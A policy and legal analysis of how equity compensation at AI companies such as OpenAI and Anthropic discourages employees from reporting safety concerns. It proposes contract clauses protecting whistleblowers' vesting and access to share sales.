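Vesting from the first day reduces what a new employee gives up by leaving over a concern. If a $2.4 million grant vests evenly over four years, $200,000 of it has vested after four months. With a cliff, a minimum wait before any equity vests, an employee who left then could get nothing. OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six before dropping it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The company told staff that it ended the wait to encourage new employees to take risks.

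Fortune (2026) reported that two people who still worked at Anthropic had publicly confirmed some of Coxon's claims. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment science, or how to make AI systems behave as people intend. So an employee could make at least part of Coxon's argument without resigning. But Hubinger is senior, and he was confirming a widely held opinion. A junior employee can infer little from his example about what would happen if she disclosed a failed safety test.

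### A damaging report lowers the value of what the reporter keeps

Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, when he criticized both companies. If his warning had persuaded investors to value OpenAI less, he would have lost money even if OpenAI had done nothing to him.

Equity also discourages reporting because a report can lower the company's value. Suppose every protection works and Karim keeps his full $3.5 million in equity. If his report lowers the company's value by 10%, he loses $350,000. If it lowers the value by 17%, he loses $595,000, as much as the protections saved him. The protections slightly increase this loss, because an employee who keeps more equity loses more when its value falls.

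Stock options can magnify the loss from a fall in the share price. If the price falls by 10%, from $120 to $108, the gain from exercising an option at $100 falls by 60%, from $20 to $8. A restricted stock unit in the same company loses 10%. Options with a very low exercise price, like many held by Anthropic's early staff, behave almost like shares.

A report does not always lower the company's value. Investors may never learn of a confidential report to a regulator, and they may already have accounted for the risks described in a general warning. Two months after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, more than three times the price selected shareholders had received in April. The price might have been higher without his warning, but investors still bought the shares. Evidence of a specific hidden defect in a company's main product would probably worry investors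 more than a general warning.

What an employee loses by reporting depends on what would have happened if they had stayed silent. If the danger would eventually have caused a disaster, an early report may save the company and the reporter's equity with it. An employee who cannot sell for years therefore has a financial reason to get a serious problem fixed, preferably internally, while one who expects to sell in a tender offer next month has a reason to wait until after the sale.

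### Stock options and silence about accounting fraud

Most evidence on whether equity keeps employees quiet comes from research on accounting fraud. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) examines whether companies that misreported their finances gave ordinary employees more stock options, and whether those that gave more had fewer whistleblowers.

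A Columbia Business School study (2016) used shareholder class actions to identify companies accused of misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The sample had 784 cases at 663 companies and covered 1,243 company-years of alleged violations. The comparison group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had no alleged violation. The researchers measured each company's option grants to rank-and-file employees as a percentage of all its shares.

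At a conference that ProMarket covered, Call reported that companies granted options worth an average of 2.49% of their shares while misreporting, compared with 1.62% at the comparison companies. The companies that misreported had averaged 2.17% before the violations and averaged 1.67% after the violations ended.

The difference between misreporting companies with and without a whistleblower was larger. Companies where an employee had gone to a regulator or the media granted 1.37% during the violation, while the others granted 2.44%, or 78% more. According to Posner (2016), a summary of the research, employees held options on 3.47% of the shares at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14% at those without.

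Rajgopal said in Columbia's press release that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing. The data fit that conclusion but do not establish it. The researchers called their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why any employee spoke or stayed silent. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Sloan, 2016), a published response, agrees that the evidence is largely circumstantial and finds it puzzling in several respects.

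The averages call for caution. Misreporting companies granted 0.87 percentage points more than the comparison companies, but 0.55 points of that gap existed before the misreporting began, so only the remaining 0.32 looks like a response to it. Options would also be an expensive way for managers to buy silence, since they would go to thousands of employees who knew nothing about the fraud.

Companies with generous option plans may differ in other ways that affect whistleblowing, such as having happier or more loyal employees. *When Employees Speak Up*, which examines 1,447 securities class actions filed between 2002 and 2022, starts from the expectation that dissatisfied employees notice more signs of misreporting and are more willing to act as confidential witnesses. If generous companies have fewer dissatisfied employees, they could have fewer whistleblowers even if nobody thought about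 the value of their options. The sample also contains only companies that were eventually sued, so it leaves out any fraud that employees kept entirely hidden.

An experiment can separate these explanations better because the researcher decides who holds which options. For their unpublished draft *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson assigned 211 participants to four conditions, in which the options vested either soon or much later and the share price was either above or below the exercise price.

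When vesting was near, participants were more willing to report if their options were valuable, but when it was distant, they were more willing if the options were worthless. More valuable equity therefore did not always make them less willing to report. Participants were only saying what they would do, and people may be braver in a questionnaire than at work. Still, the experiment tested the effect of vesting timing, which Call and colleagues could not do because they had no data on when options vested.

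Scheetz and colleagues offer two explanations for the first result. People with valuable options may want to stop the fraud before it damages the company, or they may plan to sell first and report afterward. About half of the participants who held stock options in real life said that after discovering fraud they would sell if they could, which would often be illegal insider trading. An employee of a private AI company usually can't sell until the next tender offer, and might put off reporting the danger until then.

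## Writing a contract term that bars forfeiture for good-faith reporters

A company can promise by contract not to take equity from people who report dangers, without waiting for Congress. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025, was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The drafter must decide whom the promise protects, what they may report and to whom, how well founded a report must be, and what the company may not do in response.

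### Whom to protect, and for which reports

Current employees have the most unvested equity to lose, but the term should also cover former employees, because OpenAI aimed its threat at people who were leaving. Contractors and advisers often hold no equity, so including them costs a company little. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, some laws define "employee" in a way that excludes them. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) would also protect board members and anyone who helps a whistleblower. A colleague who reruns a failed safety test to confirm the result may have as much equity at stake as the person who reports it.

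The term should also cover people who are still preparing a report. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present safety findings to its leaders (BAM Law, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*). Kim says he had given earlier warnings, but a company might fire another employee before they have reported anything.

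A term that protects only reports of lawbreaking is the easiest to apply but leaves out lawful dangers. A catastrophe threshold excludes minor complaints but requires the employee to forecast a death toll. LawAI imagines tests showing that a model gives extremely effective help with building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. An early version of California's SB 53 would probably not have protected an employee who reported this, because it covered only four listed kinds of harm. A term covering "substantial and specific danger" would include lawful dangers without requiring a forecast of deaths. Wilson and colleagues would also cover breaches of a company's public safety commitments, which give a judge a written standard to apply. This category can only supplement a danger test, because a company may not have made any commitments.

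### Managers, regulators, evaluators and the press

Managers and directors can usually fix a problem fastest, and telling them reveals no secrets to outsiders. But if the term covers only internal reports, an employee has no protected way to report the problem elsewhere when the board does nothing.

Employees who report a risk to regulators may need to disclose trade secrets. Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, as LawAI explains. The company can close much of this gap with a contract term that lets employees disclose its secrets to regulators when they report a danger that breaks no law. It cannot give that permission for secrets belonging to its customers or partners.

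Reports to outside evaluators are harder for such a term to cover. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that California law protects reports made to the government or within the company, but not those made to private third parties or the press, which he thinks it probably should not protect. Yet Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he said publicly that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A company that invites an evaluator in could name it in the contract as a permitted recipient and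 specify what employees may share with it.

A journalist may publish what a regulator would keep confidential, and publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others copy it. A cautious company might therefore protect public statements only if they reveal no trade secrets. A more generous company could also promise not to take back a leaker's vested equity.

### Good faith or reasonable belief

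Illinois protects employees who have a "good faith belief" that they are reporting a substantial and specific danger, while federal employees must "reasonably believe" it to be protected. Suppose Karim misreads a test log, an error any competent colleague would have noticed, and reports a danger that does not exist. He meets the good-faith standard because he was honest, but he may not meet the reasonable-belief standard.

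"Good faith" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the reporter's motives as well as her honesty. If Ruth has solid evidence that her manager falsified a safety test and reports him partly because she dislikes him, the company could argue that she acted in bad faith. Under a reasonable-belief test, her dislike would not matter.

Wilson and colleagues want reasonable belief read broadly enough to protect people who are honestly mistaken. A contract can do this by defining a belief as reasonable if someone with the reporter's information and training could have held it, whether or not most experts would have agreed. Experts disagree too much about AI risk for a majority view to be a fair test. Honesty alone should be enough to protect vested equity, since a careless mistake is a poor reason to take $2 million that someone has already earned.

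### Which acts to bar

If a company promises only "not to retaliate", a court has to decide whether taking equity counts as retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues worry that a court applying the bills before Congress might consider a private company's equity too speculative to value, so they would add a sentence to the bills that names equity clawbacks. A contract should likewise name cancellation, forced repurchase, halted vesting, a shortened period for exercising options and exclusion from share sales. It should also bar the company from treating the report as cause for dismissal, since a dismissal "for cause" may trigger several of these losses.

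Halted vesting is the most expensive loss to prevent. Ruth has six quarterly installments left when her company fires her. Accelerated vesting would give her all 15,000 units immediately. She would not have to depend on the company to deliver them over the next eighteen months, but accelerated vesting could reward someone who expected to be fired anyway and reported something first. Continued vesting would give her the same units on the original dates. A company that finds this too generous could limit it to one year, which would give her 10,000 units.

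### A model clause

The following wording adopts most of these choices. "Holder" means a current or former employee, contractor, adviser or director who holds the company's equity. "Guardian" means an independent organization named in the contract. A lawyer would have to adapt the text to state law, tax rules and the company's documents.

> 1. A Protected Report is a statement that a Holder makes, prepares to make or helps someone else make, and that the Holder reasonably believes shows a breach of law, a substantial and specific danger to the public or to national security, or a breach of the Company's published safety commitments. A belief is reasonable if a person with the Holder's information and training could have held it. For vested equity, an honest belief is enough. The Holder's motive is irrelevant.
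> 2. The Holder may report to a manager, a director, a public authority, a lawyer or an evaluator listed in the Schedule, and may give them the confidential information they need to assess the report. The Holder may also speak publicly without revealing trade secrets.
> 3. The Company will not, because of an actual or suspected Protected Report, cancel, reduce or repurchase equity, stop or delay vesting, shorten an exercise period, exclude the Holder from a share sale, or treat a departure as being for cause.
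> 4. If the Company dismisses a Holder, it will give its reasons in writing within seven days and may not add others later. If the Company dismisses a Holder within twelve months after a written Protected Report, the Holder's equity will continue to vest on schedule unless the Company proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the Holder without the report. For any other dismissal, the Holder must first show that a Protected Report contributed to it. Repeating a report does not restart the twelve months.
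> 5. This term overrides the equity plan and any other agreement, and binds the Company's successors. The Company may not reduce a Holder's rights under it unless both the Holder and the Guardian consent in writing.
> 6. The Holder may take a dispute to court or to arbitration and may discuss it publicly. The Company will pay the Holder's reasonable legal fees as they fall due.

### When the company gives another reason: the dismissal of January 2026

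A company that wants to punish a reporter will rarely give the report as its reason. But some people who report dangers have also done something that deserves dismissal.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. Altman had announced the feature in October 2025. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. The Wall Street Journal reported that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination (recounted in Thubron, 2026, *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*). She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*).

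The timing proves little, though it looks suspicious. A company has to deal with a discrimination complaint whatever the accused person thinks of a product. Like her, an advisory council on well-being and AI had asked OpenAI to reconsider the feature. A judge would want to know who decided to fire her, when the colleague complained, and how the company had treated others accused of similar conduct. OpenAI would hold most of that evidence.

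It is also unclear whether she would have qualified under the model clause. Sayidali and colleagues write that she raised child-safety concerns, which might well describe a substantial and specific danger, but a general view that the feature was unwise would not. Raising objections is part of a policy executive's job, so if every objection triggered twelve months of special protection, the company could hardly ever dismiss her without having to justify it to a court. The clause limits this problem by requiring a written report and not restarting the twelve months when someone repeats it.

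### Three rules on the burden of proof

A **sole-cause** rule requires the employee to prove that the report was the only reason for her dismissal. A **contributing-factor** rule requires her to prove only that the report played some part, but the company can still win by proving that it would have dismissed her anyway. A **presumption** for a fixed period requires her to show only that she made a protected report and that the company dismissed her within, say, twelve months. The company then has to prove that it would have dismissed her without the report.

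| Reason for dismissal | Sole cause | Contributing factor | Presumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company invents misconduct | Employee must disprove the invented reason, often without access to the records | Employee wins if she can link the report to the dismissal | Employee wins unless the company can support its story |
| A minor breach that the company usually tolerates, plus the report | Employee loses | Employee probably wins | Employee probably wins |
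| Serious misconduct with good records | Employee loses | Employee loses | Employee loses |
| Serious misconduct with poor records | Employee loses | Uncertain | Employee may win |

The rule for proving retaliation can matter more than the promise of continued vesting. Without protection, Karim's expected loss of unvested equity was $375,000. Suppose that after a retaliatory dismissal he had a 10% chance of proving his case under a sole-cause rule, 50% under a contributing-factor rule and 80% under a presumption. Continued vesting would then be worth $37,500, $187,500 or $300,000 to him, respectively. These chances are guesses, but a sole-cause rule would leave him little reason to rely on the promise.

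A company can rebut a presumption by showing that it fired someone for misconduct, which answers the usual objection that wrongdoers could protect themselves by filing a report. Suppose a colleague accuses an engineer named Leo of harassment on 1 March. Leo hears of the complaint and on 3 March sends the board a report about a real security flaw. The company investigates the harassment, finds that it happened, and fires him on 2 April. Under a sole-cause rule, his claim fails at once. Under the other two rules, the company can defeat it with the earlier complaint, the results of its investigation, and evidence that it had fired others for similar conduct. Leo loses his unvested equity, and the board still learns about the flaw.

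Leo does better if the evidence against him appears only after his report. Suppose the company finds in April that he has been padding his expenses, and fires him. If it normally just asks people to repay the money, it probably fired him because of the report, and he should keep vesting. But if it would have fired anyone for this and kept no record of earlier cases, he may keep $1 million or more that he does not deserve. A company can reduce that risk by keeping proper records, while an employee can do little about records she cannot see, which is a good reason to prefer the presumption. Replacing "clear and convincing evidence" with "more likely than not" would protect the company better against people like Leo, but would also make it easier for a company to defend an invented reason.

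Wilson and colleagues propose a stricter standard for employers. Once the employee has made an initial case, the employer would have to show that the dismissal was "unrelated" to the report. Read literally, this could let Leo win if his report had annoyed one of the people who fired him, even if they would have fired him anyway.

Written reasons make any of these rules easier to apply. Korbak wrote that OpenAI explained his firing only verbally and gave no details of what he had said to METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In a later statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.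 It also alleged a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published. If the company had to commit to written reasons within seven days, an employee would know which allegation to answer. The company could still withhold the names of witnesses and complainants.

### How a well-drafted clause can fail

A clause in Ruth's offer letter may not protect her if her equity plan gives the board absolute discretion and takes priority over other documents. The company should put the same wording in the plan and in every grant agreement. If its bylaws or charter conflict with the clause, it has to amend those too, because a contract with one employee cannot change them.

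Boards can usually amend equity plans. Plans often require a holder's consent to changes that harm an existing grant, but the board may have the power to interpret that requirement. Even when consent is required, a company could pressure a departing employee into signing a release that waives the clause, much as OpenAI did with its exit papers.

Even if the company keeps its promise not to take Ruth's equity, it could still sue her for breaching a separate secrecy agreement. Sayidali and colleagues cite a Government Accountability Office report finding that sweeping secrecy agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. The secrecy agreement should therefore repeat the exception for protected reports in words an employee can understand without a lawyer.

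Many employment contracts require employees to take future disputes to arbitration. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, and an arbitrator may know more about the technology. But the proceedings are usually private, so colleagues may never learn that the company broke its promise. LawAI recommends that lawmakers copy a federal securities law whose protections employees cannot waive by any agreement, including one to arbitrate future disputes. The model clause lets the Holder choose between arbitration and court.

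Even when a breach is clear, a contract term is of little use to someone who cannot afford to sue. Kim filed his case against xAI in June 2026, nine months after his dismissal. Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) lists five claims, four of them based on statutes or public policy. The fifth is breach of the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an implied duty not to deprive the other party of a contract's benefits. An express clause would make such a claim easier, but Kim would still need lawyers. The contract could help by providing for legal fees to be paid in advance, setting a method for valuing the shares, and preventing the company from holding disputed shares.

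### Making the promise hard to withdraw

The promise is harder to withdraw quietly if someone outside the employment relationship can enforce it. The company could sign an agreement with the Guardian for the benefit of all Holders. Ruth could then sue as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone whom a contract between two others is intended to benefit, and the Guardian could sue if she was too frightened or too poor to do so. Under American contract law, the two parties can often change such a promise until the beneficiary accepts or relies on it, so the agreement should state that each Holder's rights become fixed on the day of the grant.

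Requiring the Guardian's consent also protects people who sign under pressure. If Ruth signs a release in her last week, it doesn't affect the clause until the Guardian, which has nothing to lose, approves it. A vote of all equity holders would be a weaker safeguard, because current employees might give up former employees' rights in return for a better share sale. But the Guardian's consent adds little if the company chooses it, funds it and can replace it at will. Giving the Guardian a fixed term and paying it in advance would help keep it independent.

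None of this obliges the company to include the clause in new grants. It could honor every existing promise and still drop the clause for next year's recruits, or from a current employee's next grant. To prevent that, the company could put the obligation in its charter and require the Guardian's consent to change it. Directors may reasonably hesitate to put untested wording in the charter, so they could adopt the clause by contract first, with a commitment to offer it in all grants for three years, and amend the charter once they have seen how it works.

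## Securing access to share sales for former and dissenting employees

A contract can bar a company from excluding someone from a share sale for making a report, as the model clause does. But the company still decides whether to hold a sale, who may take part, and whose orders to cut when too many people want to sell. Any of these decisions can keep a former employee from selling her shares, even if no one mentions her report.

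### How a tender offer works

The company first finds a buyer, usually an outside investor. In August 2026, however, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. The company and the buyer then agree on a price, often based on the latest funding round. In late 2024, for example, SoftBank offered $210 a share, which matched the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's funding round that October. Employees can normally only accept the price or keep their shares.

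Next, the company decides who may sell and how much. It may require a minimum holding period, and it usually caps each person's sales. The cap in the SoftBank sale was $10 million (Goldman, 2024, *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*). OpenAI raised it to $30 million in 2025 at investors' request, according to The Decoder. Eligible holders then have a few weeks to choose how much to sell.

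If sellers offer fewer shares than the buyer wants, everyone sells their full order. That happened in Anthropic's sale of April 2026, when employees kept so many shares that some investors got fewer than they had asked for (TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026)). If sellers offer more shares than the buyer wants, the sale is oversubscribed, and the company must either cut every order by the same percentage or fill some sellers' orders before others'.

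### What exclusion costs

Suppose Ruth's company fires her and never invites her to another share sale. The company holds one every year at a steady $120 a unit and lets each participant sell a fifth of the vested units they still hold. Ruth has 20,000 vested units, so if she had been invited, she could have sold 9,760 of them over three years for about $1.17 million. Her units are still worth $2.4 million on paper, but she can't sell them to anyone else or borrow against them without the company's consent. She can't use them to pay her rent or her lawyer, and she never will if the company fails before it lists its shares.

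An employee excluded from share sales cannot choose when to sell. Ruth would have to leave most of her wealth in a company that she believes is running a serious risk. Exclusion can still turn out to be lucky. Anthropic employees who sold in April 2026 missed out when the share price more than tripled by November.

### OpenAI's rules before June 2024

OpenAI held three rounds of share sales between mid-2021 and March 2024, and told employees it would try to hold one roughly every year. Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* carries CNBC's report on an internal document it obtained describing how these sales worked. Former employees typically sold months after current employees, and in at least two rounds they could sell only $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees. People who had left for a competitor were excluded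 from these rounds and could sell only to OpenAI directly or to an investor it had approved in advance.

OpenAI said it made former employees wait to avoid delaying the sale for current employees, and to learn how much current employees wanted to sell before it committed to terms for everyone else. It separated competitors' employees from the others because the law required it to give certain information to everyone in the same offer, and its earlier offers had disclosed detailed financial data and unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. Wanting to keep such information from competitors is reasonable, but it justifies only a separate sale. It does not explain why former employees who had not joined a competitor could sell only a fifth as much as current employees.

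OpenAI denied treating people unequally. It told CNBC, as it had told Vox in similar terms, that all "eligible" current and former employees had been able to sell at the same price. Even if that was true, former employees could still have been much worse off, because the statement covered the price and not how much each person could sell. A former employee with $10 million in vested units would have needed five rounds to sell what a current employee could sell in one, and OpenAI had held only three.

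OpenAI also had wide discretion over who was "eligible". Its exit papers allowed former employees to take part in sales only if they complied with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". A company could easily decide that someone who had warned outsiders about a model had broken one of its policies. In late May 2024 a former employee asked OpenAI whether, and under what circumstances, it would exclude anyone from a sale. He had received no answer when CNBC published its report.

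### The revised policy and the sales that followed

OpenAI changed its policy in June 2024. According to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, which republishes a second CNBC report, current and former employees would have the same sales limit, and former employees who had joined competitors could take part like any others. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the clause that let it buy out former employees, and to revise its documents to match. It kept one preference for current employees, whose orders it would fill first if a sale was oversubscribed.

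The SoftBank sale that followed was more generous to former employees, who now had the same $10 million cap as current employees. Goldman reports that if too many people wanted to sell, current employees could still count on selling up to the full amount, while former employees could count on selling only up to $2 million, which had previously been their cap. Even Dario Amodei and other founders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI in 2021, seemed to qualify.

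In October 2025 OpenAI allowed holders to sell up to $10.3 billion of shares, but they sold only $6.6 billion, according to Newsio (2025), so the preference for current employees made no difference. Former employees could again take part, but reports differ on the conditions. Newsio reports that participants must have held their shares for more than two years, whereas Fortune (2025) reported before the sale that they must have worked at the company for at least two years. Someone whom OpenAI fired after eighteen months would eventually meet the first condition but could never meet the second.

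Former employees also took part in the August 2026 sale, so OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to admit them as a group. In 2024 it gave them the same cap. It could still have excluded a particular critic, and general press reports of a sale would be unlikely to reveal that. Anyone it excluded would still need its consent to sell privately.

Less is known about how Anthropic chose its sellers before it went public. In February 2026 it planned to let "some employees" sell, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). IBTimes UK describes the eventual sellers as selected shareholders, including current and former employees, who sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion. So former employees were not excluded as a group, but "selected" could mean anything from a length-of-service rule to a decision about each person.

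### How a priority rule can exclude former employees

A company can shut former employees out of a sale without making a decision about any of them individually. The example below uses figures from the SoftBank sale, in which about 400 eligible people held stock worth $2 billion, or $5 million each on average, and SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion. It assumes that each person holds exactly $5 million and wants to sell all of it. The table shows how much each former employee could sell.

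| Rule for an oversubscribed sale | 300 current and 100 former employees | 320 current and 80 former employees |
|---|---|---|
| Cut every order by the same percentage | $4 million | $4 million |
| Fill current employees' orders first | $1 million | $0 |
| Fill current employees' orders first, but guarantee each former employee $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

If there are 320 current employees, their orders use up all $1.6 billion. Former employees then sell nothing, even though the company has formally invited all of them and they have the same cap and price as everyone else. A $2 million guarantee would prevent this, and would reduce current employees' sales only from $5 million to $4.5 million each.

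If current employees get to sell first, a higher cap on each person's sales can leave less room for former employees. The Decoder reports that about 75 people each sold the full $30 million in 2025, or about $2.25 billion in total. If those people had all been current employees and buyers had wanted no more than that, nobody else could have sold any shares.

A priority rule also weakens the contractual protection against retaliation. If Ruth's company fires her over a report and her order in the next sale goes unfilled, the company can truthfully say that it treats every former employee the same. Her lawyer would have to argue that the dismissal was itself retaliation, and that the company should make up for the lost sale because the dismissal moved her to the back of the queue.

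### Whether American law requires equal treatment

US law generally does not require a private company to treat every shareholder equally in a tender offer. The SEC's basic rules, which also cover private companies, prohibit fraud, require an offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, and require prompt payment. A separate rule requires the buyer to open the offer to every holder of the same class of shares and to pay them all the highest price it pays anyone. But that rule generally applies only if the company has registered its shares under the securities laws, which most private companies have not done.

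Practitioners made similar points to CNBC about OpenAI's old rules. Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps technology workers sell shares in private companies, said companies have a lot of latitude if the contract provides for it. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, said OpenAI was playing "hardball" but that many private companies keep broad discretion over their shares.

Lawyers saw a better argument for people who had joined competitors. One said these former employees might plausibly claim that OpenAI was penalizing them for taking another job, which a new Federal Trade Commission rule would have prohibited. A federal court blocked that rule in August 2024, before it took effect, although California has long banned non-compete agreements. This argument would not help a whistleblower who joined a nonprofit or could not find another job. Excluding someone might still break a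 contract or a law against retaliation, but that person would have to prove it.

### Terms that would secure access

Because the law leaves so much to the contract, a company that wants its employees to feel safe has to guarantee equal access there. The following terms would extend the model clause, and "Holder" has the same meaning as before.

> 1. The Company will invite every Holder of vested equity to each share sale, whether or not the Holder still works for the Company. Any minimum holding period runs from the date of the grant and continues after the Holder leaves.
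> 2. The price and the individual cap will be the same for every Holder. If Holders offer more than the buyers will take, the Company will cut every order by the same percentage.
> 3. The Company may exclude a Holder only if a law or court order requires it, and must give the Holder written reasons at least ten business days before the sale closes.
> 4. If the Company excludes a Holder, or a Holder sells less than half of an order, the Company will, for the next six months, consent to a private sale of the remainder to any lawful buyer that is not a competitor.

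Companies will probably object most to equal cuts, because they hold these sales partly to keep their staff. Fortune (2025) noted that a sale could help OpenAI persuade employees to turn down competitors' lavish offers, and paying former employees does not help with that. A company could compromise by filling current employees' orders first but guaranteeing everyone else a minimum. A $2 million minimum would let Ruth sell 83% of her vested units if the cap allowed it, so she would lose little by the compromise, but someone with $20 million in vested equity would lose much more.

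The company may also need to keep its secrets from people who work for competitors. It could hold a separate sale for them on the same day, with the same price and cap, and disclose only what the law requires. The contract should define "competitor" narrowly, so that the company cannot apply the word to a safety organization or a journalist's employer.

The right to sell elsewhere is the most intrusive of the four terms, because a private company normally wants to choose its shareholders. It is also the only one that still helps if the company breaks the others. A small private sale would probably bring a lower price, and securities law would still limit who could buy. But a company that doesn't want unfamiliar shareholders can avoid them by letting the Holder into the main sale. None of the terms requires the company to hold a main sale, so it could still make everyone wait, including the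 employees it most wants to keep.

### What a stock-market listing changes

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public offering, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It later postponed its plans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027*. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company could be ready in 2027, but he gave no date and announced no decision, Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026) reports. OpenAI's former employees will therefore need tender offers for at least a few more months, and perhaps for years.

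Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Once a holder's shares are free of restrictions, she can sell them at the market price without Anthropic's permission. If she later sues for retaliation, a court can look up what her shares were worth. SpaceX, whose AI division is xAI, had listed in June, though its existing shareholders could not sell in the offering (The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*).

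The lock-up delays much of this benefit. It lasts up to 180 days for most of Anthropic's existing holders and up to 365 for its founders and largest shareholders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Financial Express reports that current and former employees share the first release window. This is better treatment than former OpenAI employees received before June 2024. But the share price can change a lot before holders can sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of 21%.

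Lock-ups can also allow favoritism, because the company or its underwriters (the banks that sell the offering) can often release people early. If they release loyal employees but not critics, the critics are again unable to sell when their colleagues can, though only for a few months. A contract can prevent this by requiring the company to seek any early release for all current and former employees in equal proportion.

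Current employees face further restrictions after the lock-up, including the preset trading plans that Anthropic requires most staff to use. Mint reports that these plans are also meant to let executives discuss sensitive business information with employees more openly. That openness could help employees notice problems, though the plans make selling slower.

A public listing does not protect employees' unvested equity. Holders of Anthropic options still had about $46 billion in unvested paper gains on 30 September 2026, going by the figures in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. An employee whom Anthropic dismissed the day after it went public would normally have lost her part of those gains, even if she could easily sell her vested equity.

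## Placing equity in escrow or trust, or making vesting irrevocable

Even if a contract entitles an employee to keep her equity, a company that controls the share register can cancel her units and leave her without them until a court or arbitrator rules. To prevent this, the company could place the equity, or money to replace it, with a neutral third party. It could also agree in advance that vesting continues during a dispute.

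No AI company appears to have placed equity in escrow or trust, or made vesting irrevocable, to protect whistleblowers, although a private contract could include such a term. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends naming equity in the compensation that whistleblowers can recover. It would also let a whistleblower obtain a temporary court order by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law. It does not propose escrow or a trust. The best evidence on how these arrangements would work comes mainly from company mergers and from laws that give dismissed workers their jobs back during a dispute.

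### Four designs

Escrow means holding property with a neutral third party who releases it only when stated conditions are met. In mergers, the buyer of a private company often leaves part of the price with an escrow agent for a year or more, in case the company turns out to have hidden debts. The agent pays out when both sides sign the same instruction or when a court or arbitrator rules, and does not itself decide who is right.

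An employer that tried to cancel an employee's equity could likewise transfer the disputed equity to an escrow agent immediately. The agent's limited role would suit these disputes, which often depend on the employer's motive. Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026, believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, while OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press. An escrow agent could not settle that disagreement. Restricted stock units are only promises to deliver shares, so the company would have to issue the shares to the agent or bind itself to issue them when the agent asked.

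With permanent custody, an independent trustee holds every employee's equity from the day it is granted. The company cannot quietly cancel one person's shares, because the trustee is the registered owner. The trustee would also take part in every share sale on the employees' behalf and would notice if the company tried to leave someone out.

Continued vesting needs no third party because the company itself promises that vested equity is irrevocable and that unvested equity will keep vesting, or vest at once, if it dismisses someone over a protected disclosure. Companies already continue or accelerate vesting for other reasons. After Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq, a maker of AI chips, nearly 90% of Groq's employees joined Nvidia. EquityList's *Accelerated vesting* reports that their unvested equity became Nvidia stock that continues to vest, and that about 50 employees received everything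 immediately.

The last design is a cash reserve. The company deposits money with a trustee, who pays an employee the value of any shares the company wrongly withholds. Companies may find this design the easiest to accept because they keep full control over who owns their shares.

| | Escrow after a dispute begins | Permanent trustee | Continued or accelerated vesting | Cash reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
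| Who holds title | Escrow agent | Trustee | Employee, once she receives shares | Company keeps the shares; trustee holds the cash |
| Who votes | Nobody until the ruling | Trustee, as each employee instructs | Employee, once she receives shares | Nobody |
| What triggers release | Joint instruction or final ruling | Vesting | Vesting date, or dismissal if vesting accelerates | Ruling that the company withheld shares |
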